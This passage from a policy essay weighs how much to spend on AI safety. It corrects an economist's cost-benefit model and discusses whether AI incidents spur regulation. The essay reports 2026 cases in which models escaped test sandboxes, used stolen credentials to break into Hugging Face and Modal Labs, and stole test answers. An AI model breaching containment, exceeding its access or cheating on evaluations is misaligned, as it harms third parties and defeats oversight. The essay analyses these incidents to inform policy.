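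The American centre has gained support partly by serving another goal, much as the asteroid search did. The White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting its parent agency's by 28 percent, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress. The stated purposes of the increase include American "technological and marketplace dominance" and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As with the asteroid survey, such a law would not itself provide money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

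### How AI differs from the other threats

Many of the warnings about AI come from people who make it. Jones names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have described the technology as both promising and potentially catastrophic. DuPont, by contrast, played down the danger of CFCs. A warning from people who profit from a product can be more credible than most, because it may lead to rules that cost them money. But it also advertises the product's power, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than large companies. Officials can't tell from the warning alone which motive is stronger, so they need evidence from people with no stake in the industry.

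AI developers also influence how large the danger is and when it arrives, whereas people cannot delay an asteroid. But each developer has a reason to hurry. In an interview with Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school, Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each participant leave all of them worse off. A laboratory cannot stop the others by slowing down, and it may believe that it is more careful than they are, so it keeps racing. Countries face a similar problem when they decide whether to cut emissions.

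Estimates of the risk from AI are guesses because, unlike with epidemics, there are no past cases to count. Jones uses 1 percent, and Toby Ord estimates 10 percent.

According to Coefficient Giving, many experts now think that transformative AI, which would reshape the economy and society, could arrive within a few years. The funder argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire people and make plans. If the danger comes that soon, waiting for a definite signal may leave too little time to respond.

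### Jones's calculation

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a danger that could kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending on safety makes this less likely but leaves people with less to consume in the meantime. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much well-being as the lower risk is worth. Rearranging that condition gives

safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life.

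*Responsiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones finds it plausible that this is at least 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would cut a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. He suggests a risk of 1 percent over two decades. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The rough answer is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent, without counting future generations.

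Responsiveness is a guess, and it also changes with the amount spent. An extra 1 percent is $20 million if the world spends $2 billion on safety but $2 billion if it spends $200 billion, and the larger sum could achieve far more or could go to projects that hardly help. In the fuller model, Jones therefore assumes that risk falls along a curve as spending rises. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk. Spending one full year of GDP removes half of that removable part, which leaves a risk of 0.75 percent, and each further year of GDP halves what is left of the removable part.

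Jones then solved for the best budget under different assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk, not 50 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
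| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of it | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying several other assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them.

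In Jones's model, the best budget is zero when even the first dollar is not worth spending. An approximate test for this multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile when the result is above 1, and in the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

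In the model's exact solution, the United States should spend money on AI safety only if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 15 percent of the removable risk. If it would remove 20 percent, the country should spend over $2 trillion a year, but no evidence could distinguish 20 percent from 15 percent.

### A problem with the units

The recommended budgets also fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. American GDP is about $86,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each person about $136,000. In return, the risk of death falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction in risk is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost.

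The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. One unit in the model is ten years of income, so a life worth 180 years of consumption should count as 18 units, but the model uses 180. With matching units, the best budget in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones's figures are therefore much too high for the risks he assumes, but very large budgets can still make sense for someone who accepts the survey's estimates.

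The rough formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 per person, and has to cover all ten years. As a check, 1 percent more spending would be $10 per person, which is also the value of cutting a person's risk of death by one in a million at $10 million a life. For 340 million Americans, the total comes to about $34 billion a year. If responsiveness is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the figure drops to $3.4 billion, not far above what the whole world spends now, and if it is 0.1, the figure rises to $340 billion.

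### What the next billion dollars has to achieve

We can calculate a break-even point without estimating how risk falls as spending rises. If each American life is valued at $10 million, $1 billion is worth spending when it saves at least 100 American lives on average, which means cutting the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in ten million. If only American lives count, spending would be proportionate until the next $1 billion reduced the risk by less than that.

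Jones's baseline assumes that the first billion dollars cuts the risk by about 1 in ten million, which is too little to justify the cost. Shulman and Thornley assumed figures for a broader package of measures that work out to a cut of 25 in ten million per billion dollars. The break-even point lies between these two assumptions, which differ by a factor of more than 20, and neither is based on measurement.

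Jones's curve probably understates the value of small budgets, because it treats the first billion dollars as barely more useful than the hundredth, whereas funders normally try to support the most promising work first. The $2 billion to $3 billion the world now spends each year would pay for itself if it removed one ten-thousandth of a 1 percent risk. Current spending probably achieves that small a reduction if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent.

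Justifying larger sums requires stronger assumptions about how much risk the spending would remove. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion straightforward to justify. As a one-time expense, it would have to remove about 0.3 percent of a 1 percent risk to be worthwhile. He told Gilson that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Ten years of spending at that rate would have to remove about a tenth of that 1 percent risk. Safety research might do this, but nobody has shown that it would.

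### Whether the risk is overstated

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They consider an AI system with catastrophic aims of its own the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

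If they are right, the true risk could be far below 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, spending $3 billion a year would have to remove about a thousandth of the risk to pay for itself. That is still possible, but the case for spending hundreds of billions would be very weak.

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI risks, also compares AI with electricity but draws a different lesson. Societies took decades to make electricity safe, with insulated wires, testing laboratories and safety codes, but AI is changing within years. His position gives him an interest in describing AI as powerful, but AI has advanced quickly enough since 2025 to make a plan that relies on slow change look risky. Coefficient Giving cites AI systems that write software on their own and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies as reasons to expect large effects sooner. Fast adoption suggests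 that people will have less time to correct ordinary failures, but it does not show that extinction is likely.

The disagreement affects what to fund more than whether to fund anything. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever goes wrong, and support research that would reduce uncertainty about the risks. Much of Britain's October package would suit them. £295 million of the £415 million for AI security was for defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, which would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

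### Whether the field can absorb more money

A larger budget prevents little harm if nobody can spend it well. The Counterfactual estimates that a few thousand people work on AI risk and that only 30 to 60 people decide on grants. It concludes that research cannot absorb billions of dollars. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is its main constraint and that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If 3,000 people each cost $1 million a year in salary and computing, the total would be $3 billion, about the top of the estimate for current spending. One percent of American GDP would pay for 310,000 people at that cost.

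Funding for AI safety could soon exceed what the field can use well. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled the money that might come from the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic. In the main scenario, $6.84 billion becomes available in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well and does not catch up until 2033. The model's starting point of $220 million for the whole field in 2025 is too low. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 than the model's limit for the entire field in 2028, though this doesn't prove the limit wrong, because a funder can commit money faster than anyone can spend it usefully.

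Coefficient Giving has changed how it works so that it can give away more money. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions may mean more mistakes, but slow decisions also do harm if the lead time is only a few years. The funder also encourages organisations to spend more on computing, which can use more money without many new staff, and to offer higher salaries. Higher salaries help less if they just draw people away from the safety teams inside AI companies.

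The Counterfactual proposes spending billions on media and political campaigns instead, because those industries already have experience spending such sums. But its own example, a well-reviewed documentary about AI, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States, and a bigger budget would not necessarily have made people care.

A shortage of trained people is a reason to increase the budget gradually rather than to wait, with much of the early money going to training and new organisations. If the field needs five years to learn to use a large budget, as in PierreChuzeville's scenario, a government that postpones training until the danger is obvious will have the money before there are trained people to spend it on.

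Some preparation costs money but requires no staff. Jones compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by closing businesses and staying at home. A company that holds back a profitable model similarly gives up income. Competition, rather than a shortage of researchers, limits how long it can wait, because customers may move to a rival that released its model sooner.

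## Whether AI incidents lead to preparation

Many people doubt that argument alone will make AI companies slow down or governments step in. They expect change to follow a *warning shot*, a smaller incident that shows that a larger danger of the same kind is real.

### The case for warning shots and the reply

The risk from advanced AI is abstract, and a legislator who takes it seriously may look foolish. An incident gives everyone the same concrete example at the same time, and each legislator knows the others have seen it. The usual precedent is Chernobyl, where a nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries.

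Sceptics reply that an incident is a warning only to people who already have a way to interpret it. If an AI system caused a week of power cuts, engineers might first blame a faulty software update, and politicians might blame a foreign government. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation. Campaigners who hold this view conclude that they must explain the danger in advance, whether or not an incident comes.

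*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also objects that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system and might lead people to the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers could argue for building better AI to defend against pandemics. The supplement notes that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause of the pandemic.

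The claim about clumsy attempts is hard to test. AI systems are often strong at some tasks and weak at others, so a dangerous one might still fail where people could see it. The COVID-19 example is more convincing because it shows that even millions of deaths may not bring a particular reform.

Waiting for a warning shot also risks not getting a useful signal in time. In the earlier example of a threat with a 20 percent chance of being real, waiting was the better choice only if the chance of a timely signal was above 56 percent. A warning shot has to happen early enough, people have to interpret it correctly, and governments have to act on it. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success once the one before had succeeded, the chance of all three succeeding would be only 51 percent, which is below that threshold.

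### When past crises led to agreements

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator and the industry set up its own inspection body, but governments signed no new treaty. Fallout from Chernobyl, by contrast, spread across much of Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

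Analysts who compared crises like these, including the ozone hole and COVID-19, named five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crosses borders
- an institution able to bring governments together
- a policy ready to adopt
- governments whose interests point the same way

Other analysts started from how people react to events. They looked for harm that is visible, sudden and surprising, and that turns people against the technology. A cyberattack might not turn people against AI, because the obvious response is to buy more AI for defence.

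Both lists are rough guides. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, far more than the few well-known crises compared, so nobody can tell which conditions matter most. The analysts who started from people's reactions used judgment to grade possible incidents as pass, fail or uncertain on each point.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

AI companies test their models' hacking skills in a *sandbox*, a computer environment closed off from the internet. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. With stolen credentials and other flaws, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. They also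 hacked into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Other companies soon reported similar cases. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

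These incidents met some of the conditions for a successful warning shot. The cause was clear because the companies identified their own models. But Hugging Face had stopped the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to a test, so the public might not have learned the cause if OpenAI had kept quiet. The visible harm was small, since the models stole test answers.

There were also policy proposals to act on. In June, Anthropic had published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose incidents (Anthropic, 2026). Members of the House of Representatives had been working on a draft law since early June.

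### Statements

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day. Signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

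The employees wanted the option of a slowdown, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. They were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

Company heads went further in September. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. At the White House on 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

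On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to VandeHei and Allen, its main elements are mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside companies, and government power to block the training or release of a model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

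### What the companies did

OpenAI shut down the research model involved in the break-in and restricted access to it. It also paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model. Around the same time, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer".

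Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

The two companies also brought in outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies can remove some confidential information, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

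These measures are better evidence of commitment than the statements, because delay costs a company money and evaluators may embarrass it. But a company that adopts a measure voluntarily can drop it. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the July incident might have reached that level, but that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. NASA's rule for asteroids with a 1 percent chance of impact leaves less doubt about when it applies, because other observatories and space agencies can check the odds.

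### Laws and money

The US government had restricted AI models before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Over the following months the Trump administration began controlling access to the most advanced models. Anthropic suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were responding to what the models could do, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew that its models had attacked another company.

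Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would set up federal oversight of the most advanced models, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous model, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on the website of the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

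None of these bills had become law by early December. VandeHei and Allen sum up the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that politicians in Washington were losing patience with AI company heads by late October.

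Solender notes that crises often help the two parties cooperate, citing three large laws Congress passed after COVID-19 and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But two of those laws paid for infrastructure and semiconductors, and the third tightened gun rules. This suggests that a crisis can make Congress more productive without making it prepare for another like it.

Britain gave its AI Security Institute extra money in October, after the incidents. The White House had requested a larger budget for the American testing centre months before the July disclosure, so the incidents cannot explain that request.

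### What the incidents caused

On 4 June, Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. A few days later, Amodei asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Both proposals came before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have produced these ideas, though they may have increased support for them.

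People also gave different reasons for acting. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites sources who said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a Senate safety bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Downes (2026) says the Hugging Face break-in prompted the essay, but Amodei's first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

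| Response in 2026 | Date | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | A discussion draft existed seven weeks earlier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Sponsors introduced it two days after the disclosure |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | The text cites automated AI research and does not mention the incident |
| Senate safety bill | September | Largely a researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse's sources |
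| Amodei's call to slow down | 12 September | Faster progress, and fear of a more capable version of the July incident |
| Senators' demand for a vote on AI testing | 15 September | Their letter cites the incidents |

The employees' letter is the hardest case to judge. Nolan links it to the alarm over the break-in, which Altman said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But OpenAI helped shape the wording, and organisers would have struggled to agree on a text and collect 1,134 signatures from employees of rival companies in seven days, so they had probably started before the disclosure. The disclosure may then have persuaded more people to sign.

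The incidents seem to have sped up work that had already begun in response to rising AI capability. The two causes are hard to separate, because the break-in itself showed that the model was capable enough to escape the sandbox, which a weaker model would not have done.

The incidents also influenced which remedies people proposed. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on how companies contain their models. Better containment would help prevent another escape during a test, but it would not slow the automated research that worried the employees. This fits the sceptics' argument that an incident can draw attention to a narrower problem. The sceptics' prediction of public indifference fits less well, since the incidents led to new bills, a pause in some development and months of public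 argument.

### Critics of the companies' proposals

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance but small ones cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 50 percent at one with $100 million.

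Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, also on Lieu's website, the Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. In the example, compliance would then cost a covered company at most 10 percent of its revenue. The drawback of the exemption is that smaller models that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous.

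Other critics accept the danger but distrust the people warning about it. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

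Anthropic answers that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. This is a real problem, which the employees also describe in their letter, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any speed. Supporting a rule for everyone does not establish a company's motive either, because the leading company could stay ahead if all were delayed equally. Anthropic's own six-week delay is stronger evidence of sincerity, since its rivals did not have to wait.

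Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that optimism is wrong, risk assessments and short waits may not be enough. Sacks worries that the rules would do too much, so making them stricter to satisfy critics who find them too weak would strengthen objections like his.

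### Comparison with earlier scares

Dreier found that asteroid scares brought laws and studies before they brought budgets. The American response to the AI incidents has followed that order so far, producing bills but no new law and no new funding attributable to the incidents. A law could still come, since only 19 weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the start of December, whereas Congress set its target for finding 140-metre asteroids a year after astronomers discovered Apophis.

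Britain followed a different order, adding money to an existing institute within about three months of the disclosure. Parliament usually approves ministers' spending plans, whereas an American programme needs separate decisions to authorise and fund it. The gap between policy and funding may therefore depend partly on how a country makes its budget.

The companies' behaviour also differs from the ozone case, in which DuPont supported international limits on CFCs while facing the threat of stricter American rules. In 2026 AI company heads asked for binding rules while the president dismissed the danger and the Speaker warned against burdensome regulation. Politicians had little to lose by waiting, because AI ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns. If Congress passed it, the Kill Switch Act would give companies a strong reason to act, through penalties of up to $20 million a day.
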